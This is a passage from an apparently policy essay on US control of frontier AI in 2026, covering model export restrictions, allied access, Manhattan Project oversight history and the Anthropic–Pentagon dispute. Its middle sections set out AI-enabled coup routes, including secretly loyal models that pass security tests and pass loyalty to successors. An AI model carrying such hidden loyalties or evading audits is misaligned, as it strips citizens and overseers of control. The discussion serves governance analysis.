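| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | General public worldwide | American organisations, with foreign partners to follow |
| September | General public worldwide | Glasswing partners, including ENISA |

Restoring Mythos 5 to foreign partners took longer than restoring Fable 5. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that a European Commission spokesperson confirmed ENISA's access on 10 September, about 11 weeks after the first American organisations regained theirs. Techzine reports that the terms of European access had been in dispute for months, so the order was not the only cause of the delay. By September the programme had about 200 members,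 including NATO, and ENISA also had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These are significant gains for America's allies, but nearly all the members are organisations in rich or friendly countries, so the programme is little evidence of how the United States would treat a country that was neither.

### The rules that remain

The United States still has no published rule for when foreign governments can expect access. In early June an executive order asked companies to voluntarily show the government their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a classified threshold determines which models the order covers. In August Fortune (2026) reported that the White House would not publish its framework for vetting models and would show it only to companies that might take part.

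Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". Companies had previously chosen their own partners for such models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the government must now approve the lists of partners. The White House denies that it approves releases and says companies take part voluntarily, but after what happened on 12 June, companies may not feel free to refuse.

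*The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) argues that the embargo undermines the administration's own export programme, because governments that have just watched Washington cut off every foreigner will hesitate to build their public services on American AI. Allies are still cooperating with the United States, though. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, while still shut out of the best models. An executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere described the allies' approach as working with the United States where they can and building alternatives where they can't.

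### Positions on joint governance

The Trump administration has consistently opposed international authority over AI. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which about 60 countries supported. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes in the General Assembly against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI. The United States did endorse a vaguer declaration at a summit in New Delhi the same month.

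Pressure for stronger international action on AI risks grew during 2026. On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

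The missing signature alone shows little. The Paris Call provides for outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no common limits on risk, so signing it would have required little of the United States and proved little. The administration's broader preference for bilateral partnerships over inclusive decision-making, which Chatham House observes, is more informative. In a bilateral deal, the stronger party can set different terms for each partner and change them later.

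The United States has not offered a binding AI agreement even to its close allies. It has reasonable objections to a UN body, which might be slow and would give China a say, but these do not apply to an agreement among allies. Ikenberry's theory of strategic restraint predicts such an offer from a country whose lead may fade. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan when it had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but it has proposed nothing comparable for AI, where its lead is a matter of months.

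### Models that stay inside the companies

Foreign access to frontier models may soon depend less on export rules than on whether companies release the models at all. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in November that staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Many no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be safely released. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

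If the companies did this, ordinary Americans would lose access along with foreigners, so the decision would not necessarily reflect a wish to dominate. It would still widen the gap between a few American organisations and everyone else. Outsiders would also find it harder to judge the size of the American lead, which Fearon argues makes miscalculation more likely. The companies could share what their models produced, for example by repairing the flaws they found in European software. The United States did something similar when it began sharing its isotopes in 1947.

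### Caution or control

Officials may have restricted foreign access because they were reasonably cautious about dangerous models, or because they wanted control over what other countries could use. Several facts support the first explanation. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models' abilities to nuclear weapons, which suggests that the alarm was real. The limits on GPT-5.6 applied to most Americans as well as foreigners, and OpenAI had no dispute with the administration comparable to Anthropic's with the Pentagon. The published conditions for lifting the June order all concerned security. Journalists covering the talks reported no demand that an ally give up a tax or tariff in exchange for access.

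Even the distinction between Americans and foreigners may have had an innocent explanation. Export law lets the Commerce Department act within hours, but only on transfers to foreigners. An official who wanted to stop a release quickly would have used it whether or not he cared about nationality.

The exemptions are harder to explain as caution. From 26 June a British engineer could use Mythos 5 at an approved American company but not at a British bank, so the department evidently did not think foreigners were dangerous in themselves. It may have trusted American organisations because it could inspect and punish them, but that is not a strong reason for excluding the British institute that had already tested the safeguards. Chip policy is also hard to explain as caution. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it absurd that the same government would sell advanced chips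 to China and bar Britain from using the best American models.

The most likely explanation is that officials acted in June mainly out of alarm and found that they had a powerful tool. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* warns that access could become a privilege that Washington grants or removes at will, with allies competing for places on the trusted list. In Pettit's terms, this power over access is already a form of domination, though a mild one as long as other countries can use Kimi instead.

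Better evidence could show whether the government is acting out of caution or a desire for control. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability and whether his department had evaluated them all by the same standard. A cautious government would restrict every model that passed a set level of danger, whoever made it, and lift the restriction when the danger had passed. It would also admit foreign organisations at about the same time as American ones if they met the same security requirements. The vetting framework is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the government follows such a rule for models, and the 11 weeks that ENISA waited are only ambiguous evidence about how it treats foreign organisations.

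If the United States used access to AI as leverage in an unrelated dispute, that would be strong evidence that its motive was control. This is not far-fetched. On 15 June, while the order was in force, Human Events reported that Trump had threatened a 100 per cent tariff on French wine unless France dropped its digital services tax. If a president made the same demand by threatening to withhold Mythos, safety would no longer be a plausible explanation.

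Allies could also test American motives by asking Washington to guarantee them notice, an explanation and a hearing before it cuts off their access, except in emergencies. A government that cared only about safety would lose very little by agreeing. In his letter of 26 June, however, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time".

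## Who inside the United States would hold the advantage

On 12 June 2026, an order from one government department and a decision by one company cut off all users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in one evening, without a vote in Congress. The benevolent-hegemon premise is about how a democracy would behave, but a few people would operate the systems behind a decisive advantage on the country's behalf. Systems able to defeat China's army could presumably defeat the American one too.

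This objection matters to foreigners as much as to Americans. Once no other country can punish the United States, only American voters and courts can restrain its foreign policy. A group that had escaped their control would face no restraint on its foreign policy.

### Orders that need many hands

Anyone who abuses state power needs many people's help. A president who wanted to stay in office after losing an election would need soldiers to control the streets, police to arrest opponents and officials to keep paying both. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly or call a journalist, and a leader who expects refusals may never give the order. Written laws depend on these checks but rarely mention them. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, calls them "implicit guardrails".

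An officer's refusal does not always stop an order from being carried out. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. His superiors arrested him, and the army went in under other officers. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. The KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, other commanders wavered, and the coup collapsed in three days. The outcomes probably differed in part because too many people refused at once for the Soviet plotters to replace them all.

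The more people an unlawful order needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. Suppose the order succeeds only if everyone who receives it obeys, and each person has a 3 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is about 5 per cent if the order needs 100 people (0.97¹⁰⁰) and 86 per cent if it needs five. These figures assume that refusals are independent, and real ones are not. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argued in 2014 that officers mostly try to end up on the winning side, so a coup that looks successful meets little resistance. Human armies therefore give less protection than the 5 per cent figure suggests, though plotters can seldom be sure in advance who will join them.

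When AI does the work of soldiers and officials, fewer people have to cooperate for an order to be carried out. The AI makes fewer independent moral judgments than the people it replaces, because a million drones running copies of one model will probably all respond to an order in the same way. Automation has gone especially far inside the AI companies. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. This matters because engineers are the people best placed to notice a hidden change to a model.

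### An advantage over other Americans

Katzke and Futerman turn this into an objection to the race itself. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of a great power. Whoever directed it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed. If superintelligence were less powerful than that, as advocates could reply, it would not give the United States a decisive advantage over China either.

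Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance if the United States stayed liberal and democratic, but they doubt that it would. Developers in a race work quickly and secretly, without public input, and leave little time to design institutions that could control the result. They argue that such a project weakens the moral authority the United States would claim for racing.

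A group would need surveillance, policing and administration as well as weapons to dominate Americans. Superintelligence, as its advocates describe it, would be good at all of these. The atomic bomb gave the United States an advantage over foreign armies but gave Truman no extra power over Congress, so comparing superintelligence to the bomb understates the danger at home.

This argument builds on *Bounding Power ~∞*, a January 2024 essay by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh on whether republican government can limit a power that is close to infinite. Deudney, a political theorist, reads the republican tradition as a theory of security, in which people need protection both from anarchy and from the ruler they appoint to end it. Republics have provided this protection by dividing power. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, by the political scientist Andy Hall, cites the Greek historian Polybius,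 who thought the Roman constitution was stable because the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could each check the others, and not simply because Romans were virtuous.

Such a system works only while the parts are strong enough to resist one another. Katzke and Futerman, citing Deudney and Singh, think superintelligence might be so powerful that effective limits on it are implausible. In that case, a constitution could list limits, but nobody could enforce them. This conclusion is too strong if Americans can divide control of superintelligence as they have with the army, which the president commands but Congress funds.

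In the earlier example, American dominance was worth 60, no dominant power 50 and Chinese dominance 10. Suppose there is a chance c that a small group captures the American advantage, and that this would be as bad as Chinese dominance. An American victory is then worth 60(1 − c) + 10c, or 60 − 50c. That is better than Chinese dominance unless a takeover is certain, but better than no dominant power only if c is below 20 per cent.

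Some supporters of a national project accept that the danger is real. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including constitutional lawyers, about how to run such a project. They want the United States to win but warn that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this".

### How an AI-enabled coup might happen

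In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe in detail how a small group could seize power by using AI in place of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation it would once have needed. They think three conditions would make such a coup more likely.

One condition that could enable a coup is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. A president or general could replace staff with systems that follow his instructions, and this would require no sabotage, since most people expect a tool to obey its owner. A second is AI that is secretly loyal. The head of an AI project could train a model that passes every security test but secretly serves him, then wait until the armed forces have installed it. If that model builds the next generation of AI, it could pass the loyalty on. The third is exclusive access to AI that is better than any human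 at designing weapons, planning, persuading people or breaking into computers. A few officials or executives with such access could outmanoeuvre everyone else for months before doing anything that looked like a coup.

These conditions could lead to a seizure of power by several routes:

- An elected leader removes the checks on his power step by step, with the help of AI officials who never object.
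- Someone turns military AI against the government, after gaining control of it through the chain of command, a secret loyalty or hacking.
- A company or agency uses AI and robots to build forces of its own.

Coup plotters might not need to control most of the army. Davidson and his colleagues point out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

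Nobody knows how likely any of this is. Successful coups have been extremely rare in rich, long-established democracies, which is a good reason to be cautious about predicting one. But plotters have always needed many accomplices, and AI would change that. The gradual route is probably the most plausible in the United States, because many of its steps could be lawful and there might be no single day when people knew they had to resist. Davidson adds, in ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that democratic institutions may struggle to govern innovation at machine speed.

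### Aschenbrenner's case for government control

Aschenbrenner thinks the domestic danger is a reason for the government to take charge. He argues in Situational Awareness that the US military could already kill nearly every civilian in the country or seize power. In his view, laws, courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long kept it under control. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-standing institutions more than new ones.

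In the much less attractive alternative Aschenbrenner has in mind, private companies would develop what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. He writes that the special arrangements AI companies have made to govern themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested". He seems to mean November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Aschenbrenner thinks a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He also thinks the companies' internal controls are so poor that an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed.

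People inside the industry have had similar fears. In 2017, two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk urging him not to insist on a structure that would let him "become a dictator if you chose to", as Hall recalls in a post on a law blog hosted by Reason (2026). *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes freedom as a narrow corridor between a despotic state and a state too weak to govern. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. If Americans kept superintelligence away from their government for fear of a coup, the government might no longer be able to control the companies.

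All this makes a good case against leaving superintelligence to one company, but a weaker case that it would be safe to give it to a government.

### Soldiers and machines

The American military has about 1.3 million people on active duty, and it could seize power only if many of them took part. Automation would give whoever commanded the machines the ability to do so alone. Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote to Situational Awareness that a chief executive would not need his employees' cooperation to overthrow the government, because AI would have replaced most of them. Likewise, a president with automated forces would not need the cooperation of soldiers.

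Aschenbrenner expects the whole American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s and wants to reshape the armed forces within years. He therefore cannot argue, as other advocates might, that armies change slowly and so human officers will remain in place for decades.

A better reply is that much of the system would carry over. Presidents would still face elections, judges would still hear cases, and officers who had never wanted to rule the country still wouldn't want to. AI might even obey the law more reliably than people do, because it need not have the fear, anger or loyalty to comrades that has led soldiers to massacre civilians.

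However, an AI would not automatically be willing to refuse orders. A recruit already has a conscience when he joins the army, but developers have to train an AI to refuse, and whoever controls it later can train it to stop. Xu's superiors had to find other officers to lead his troops, whereas a government could load a different model in minutes. The institutions Aschenbrenner admires passed their tests when people could refuse orders, so a Burkean should be very reluctant to remove that safeguard.

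The chain of command for nuclear weapons, which Aschenbrenner offers as a precedent, has a similar weakness. Harris and Harris want something like it, to ensure that "no single person or group can wield this technology unchecked". But the president can order a nuclear attack without any other official's agreement. The two-person rule in missile silos exists to stop subordinates from launching without orders. A similar system for superintelligence would protect Americans from an officer who tried to misuse it, but not from a president who did.

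### Fingers on the button

Amodei accepts much more of the objection. He fears leaving too few "fingers on the button", so he wants more direct and immediate oversight as AI becomes more powerful, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

Amodei also doubts that existing law would prevent abuse. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but he thinks it would probably allow the government to record everything people say in public. Until now nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws against such uses, or even a constitutional amendment. He suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware and not to let individuals use large amounts of computing without accountability.

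Amodei considers AI companies less dangerous than democratic governments, whereas Aschenbrenner worries more about the companies. Amodei runs an AI company himself and admits that ranking them is awkward. He argues that a company lacks a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and that much of what it would need to do to seize power would be illegal or look very suspicious. His argument holds as long as the state can enforce the law against the company, but Aschenbrenner is thinking about a later stage, when the state might not be able to.

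Oversight by other branches is the right aim, but Amodei says little about how it would work. Congress and the courts can tell a president to stop, but they command no troops, and even the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the executive branch. If the drones obey only the president, a judge's ruling works only if the president chooses to follow it. To have real power, another branch would need to control something the operators could not do without.

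### One project or several

Aschenbrenner expects the leading AI companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into one national effort with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. A merger would help accountability in one way, because Congress could inspect a single project more easily than several and would know whom to blame. Hadshar and Davidson compared having one project with having several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found it very unclear which would be better, but guessed that a single project would probably be worse because it would concentrate power.

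A company's rivals employ experts who could recognise its misconduct and would gain by exposing it. Competition also forces the company to sell its best models, which puts powerful AI into many hands. A single project would face neither pressure. Its leaders could plant a secret loyalty with less risk of discovery, and they would probably be closer to the White House, since a president can give one project more attention than he could give each of several. The government could try to compensate by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a powerful project could abandon such rules much more easily than a company could ignore its competitors.

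The main arguments for a merger are that it would end the race among American companies, which might otherwise neglect safety, and would bring the best available government protection against theft of the models. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could achieve much of this without a merger. They also expect that a merger would lead China to speed up and try harder to steal the models. *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay mostly about the dangers of a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards. Someone who thinks loss of control is much more likely than a coup could reasonably prefer one project.

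*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier of AI but never at centralisation. An authoritarian government can concentrate power without domestic consequences, while a democracy that does so gives up its own strength. This is a good reason to want several developers, though having several does not make them any safer.

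Having several developers also helps only while they have similar capabilities and remain independent. If automated AI research can put the United States far ahead of China, it can also put one American company far ahead of the others. Rival companies are also not independent if the same officials direct them all. In June 2026, the administration restricted access to new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

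### Safeguards, and when to build them

Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, to avoid repeating the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which even the vice-president did not know about. Hearings would be useful mainly for bringing the project into the open, because confirmation does little to control officials afterwards. The president's party often controls the Senate. A president can also dismiss an official who refuses an order, and can often install an acting replacement for up to 210 days without a vote. If AI makes a decade's progress in a year, as Aschenbrenner expects, it would make nearly six years of progress in that time.

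A rule that several parties must approve certain actions would be harder to evade if the parties were independent, since three officials whom the president can dismiss provide little more protection than one. Leicht's *Locked Down* proposes spreading power over AI between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. A country under cyberattack could not wait for all of them to agree, but decisions to train a stronger model, change the rules a military model follows or use it inside the United States can wait a few days. For these decisions, engineers could divide a cryptographic key so that the system would accept no change without the consent of, for example, a congressional body and a court. Whoever held the data centre might still find a way around this safeguard, as they might with the allied safeguards in Forethought's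 draft treaty.

The most direct replacement for soldiers who refuse unlawful orders would be AI that also refuses them. Anthropic already tells its model Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes this rule but doubts that corporate ethics can survive the pressure for profits. Congress could require military AI to follow a similar rule and require independent auditors to check it for secret loyalties.

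Deciding which orders are unlawful would be harder. The president's lawyers and the courts might disagree, and some abuses, like the recording Amodei describes, may be legal. An AI with wide discretion to overrule elected officials would also be a danger. Hall, in Reason, counts dictatorship by the AI itself as a threat alongside dictatorship by a company or a government. A narrow rule against attacking Congress, stopping an election or firing on peaceful protesters would avoid much of this difficulty.

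The armed forces could make AI refusals more reliable by buying from several developers, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. If an unlawful operation needs three independently built models, and each has a 20 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all three comply is 0.8 per cent. Models trained in similar ways may fail together, so the real chance would be higher, but it should still be lower than with a million copies of one model.

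Fisher wants Congress and the courts to have powerful AI of their own. He also wants the United States to modernise its armed forces and remain the dominant superpower, while strengthening its checks on power on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's main investigative agency, has about 3,500 staff to examine an executive branch with about two million civilian employees. With good enough AI, it could read every order given to an automated force. The agency would need its own computing, full access to the records and a model from a developer outside the project, because a secretly loyal model would falsely report that all was well. Even then, if Congress discovered a plot, it would need someone able to stop it.

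Most of these safeguards have to be in place before anyone holds the advantage, because its holders could refuse them afterwards. Hadshar and Davidson ask in their Forethought note what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks "once it has huge amounts of power". Auditors would have to look for secret loyalties before AI began building its own successors. The first automated forces would need to have the rule on refusing orders and the divided key built in, and Congress would need its own AI while it could still cut off the project's money. The government would have to preserve several developers from the start, since it would be very hard to break up a merged project that had pulled ahead. Detailed laws on surveillance could come later, as long as Congress and the courts could still enforce them.

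Audits, second suppliers and court approvals take time, and a government that thinks a few months could decide the race will be tempted to put them off until it has won. Aschenbrenner would use part of a two-year lead to make superintelligence technically safe. Building these checks would use more of that lead, and as of December 2026 the United States appears to be only months ahead of China.

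## How American checks on such power have worked

The atomic bomb in the 1940s and advanced AI in 2026 each gave the US executive branch extraordinary power, or the prospect of it. The responses of Congress, the courts, the states and private companies are the best available evidence on whether they could restrain a president with a decisive advantage in AI. If they could not, other countries would have to rely on the president's self-restraint.

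### Hiding the bomb from Congress

Most members of Congress did not know they were funding the atomic bomb. Officials first used money that Congress had approved for other purposes, such as the work of the Army Corps of Engineers. When they needed more in 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson briefed a few congressional leaders, who put $800 million into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight members knew, according to the reporter Catie Edmondson, who describes her research in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. She read the debates in both houses and found that nobody had questioned the item.

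Legislators who asked about the Manhattan Project learned little. In February 1945 Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote that getting the money from Congress while keeping the secret was a "constant problem" (*Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, 1945). By then the project employed 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion. The War Department had refused to let Harry Truman's Senate committee, which investigated waste, visit the plutonium plant in Washington State. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson proposed showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel and a few colleagues visited the uranium plants in Tennessee only after Roosevelt's death.

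Truman had dropped his own questions in 1943, when Stimson told him that the plant's purpose was secret. He became vice-president in January 1945, and for nearly three months he was next in line to decide whether to use the bomb but knew less about it than the Speaker of the House. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Leaders* dates his first knowledge of the project to the day after Roosevelt died that April.

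Officials had a good reason for secrecy during the war, since they feared that Germany was ahead, but the secrecy continued afterwards. Steven Aftergood (2014) writes that the Manhattan Project became a template for later secret programmes, including in how little officials told Congress. A government that believed it was a few months ahead of China could make the same case for secrecy. It could hide a superintelligence project under a budget line for data centres, just as officials hid the bomb under "expediting production".

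### Civilian custody

Congress took back some control after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the bombs and the factories that made them to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. It also created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives, which the Commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". The joint committee lasted until 1977 and became one of the most powerful in the history of Congress, with great influence over reactors, budgets and secrecy. But it had no say in whether to use a bomb. The act let the president order the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces for whatever use he thought national defence required.

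On 21 July 1948, a month into the Berlin blockade, the armed forces formally asked Truman at the White House for custody of the atomic bombs. According to the official note of the meeting, the National Security Archive's *Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), they argued that the people who would deliver the bomb should keep it and get used to handling it, and that a single command would work better. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that the bomb was not simply another weapon. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, complained that 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy went on weapons, and that this made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Lilienthal wrote in his own notes, the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), that this performance could not have reassured Truman.

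Truman said the responsibility for using the bomb was his and he intended to keep it. Three days later he announced that custody of atomic weapons was a proper function of the civil authorities (Truman Library, 1948).

Civilian custody of the bombs was a physical check on the air force, which could not use them until the Commission handed them over. Both, however, answered to Truman, so the arrangement guarded against a general acting alone but not against a president.

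Even that check weakened. In 1951, during the Korean War, Truman gave the armed forces custody of nine complete bombs, which they kept on Guam. Engineers then developed weapons with the nuclear material sealed inside, and Eisenhower's advisers worried that a Soviet surprise attack would leave no time to fetch bombs from another agency. When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the armed forces held about 90 per cent of more than 18,000 weapons. Anyone who divides control of military AI should expect similar pressure, because a safeguard that takes hours looks dangerous once an enemy can strike in minutes.

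### How the decision came to rest with one person

At first, the president did not control the use of the bomb. Stimson approved the order to attack Japan in July 1945, and Truman signed nothing. General Groves later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference", according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*. Truman took control with an order the day after Nagasaki. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, passed it on when Groves reported that another bomb could be ready in about a week.

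This order did not become a general policy for three years. In May 1948 Royall asked who could authorise an atomic attack, and whether the Joint Chiefs of Staff could do so on their own. The State Department answered that the question had never officially come before it.

The National Security Council answered that September in NSC-30, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*. It left the decision to the "Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required", and advised against settling in advance whether or when the country would use atomic weapons. NSC-30 argued that nobody could foresee the circumstances of a future war. It also warned that a public debate might make the Soviets doubt American resolve and frighten western Europeans who relied on the bomb for protection. If the American people were to decide the matter at all, it argued, they should do so during an actual emergency.

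That last argument looks much worse in hindsight. The public has the least time and information in an emergency, and within about a decade missiles had cut the time available to half an hour or less. By putting off the debate until a crisis, the National Security Council in effect prevented the public from having it at all.

No statute has ever given the president sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The White House said in November 1950 that "by law" only the president could authorise the use of the bomb, but The President and the Bomb points out that no such law existed. Congress could have written one with conditions. Since 2016, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly proposed a bill to stop a president from launching a first nuclear strike unless Congress has declared war, but it has never passed.

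Civilians therefore kept control of the bomb, but Congress never gained control over its use. This probably made the world safer under Truman, because he was more reluctant to use the bomb than many of his officers. A more aggressive president would have been just as free to decide whether to use it.

When Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it, and he gave them back the same day. That check depended on the mills' owners being able to sue, which nobody could do over the atomic bomb.

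### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 Anthropic, an American company, sued over a military technology. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin described what happened next in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

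In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Dario Amodei, called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it three days to drop the remaining restrictions. If it did not, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Congress had devised to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without limits, which implied that Claude was essential to the armed forces rather than a danger to them.

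Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He formalised the designation on 3 March. The next day his under secretary, Emil Michael, told Amodei in an email about a draft contract that they were "very close".

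The government argued that only an elected government should decide how the country's forces fight. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post that MeriTalk reported that control of the armed forces belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. If one supplier may forbid something that Congress allows, another could forbid the defence of an ally. Michael also said that Anthropic had proposed, at a meeting in December, that officers telephone the company for permission when they needed an exception, which no commander would want to do in the middle of an operation.

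Anthropic answered that it had never claimed a role in military decisions. Refusing to sell a product for a particular purpose does not give a company command of the army. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to kill people without human supervision, and it argued that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI could sift everyone's data at once. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

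According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, accepting limits on these uses would have constrained it little in practice. But a spokesman's statement does not bind the next secretary, which is a reason to want the limits in writing.

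The government was right that elected officials should set these limits, but Congress had not set them, and a promise to stay within the law protects people only as well as the law does. Anthropic's contract was a poor substitute for a statute, partly because the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The courts had to decide whether the Pentagon could punish the company for insisting on those terms, which was a separate question from whether the Pentagon had to accept them.

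### Two courts, two answers

Lin suspended the sanctions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising it in public, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the sanctions. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government later backed away from the claim. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

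Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend it because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation that Lin had accepted, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

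Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, took seriously the "prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. This could happen without Anthropic interfering, because a model trained to refuse certain orders could stop by itself. Under Katsas's reasoning, a defense secretary might lawfully exclude a model because it would refuse orders, which would remove one of the main safeguards against an AI-enabled coup. American soldiers have a legal duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders, but no comparable law requires military AI to do so.

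*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling blocks both the ban across the rest of the government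 and the wider boycott.

### The June order and memorandum

According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), the dispute with Anthropic helped shape two directives on AI that Trump issued in June 2026. The executive order of 2 June set up the voluntary review of new models before release. It lets the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to qualify, and calls for a clearing house where companies and the government can work together to find and fix software flaws.

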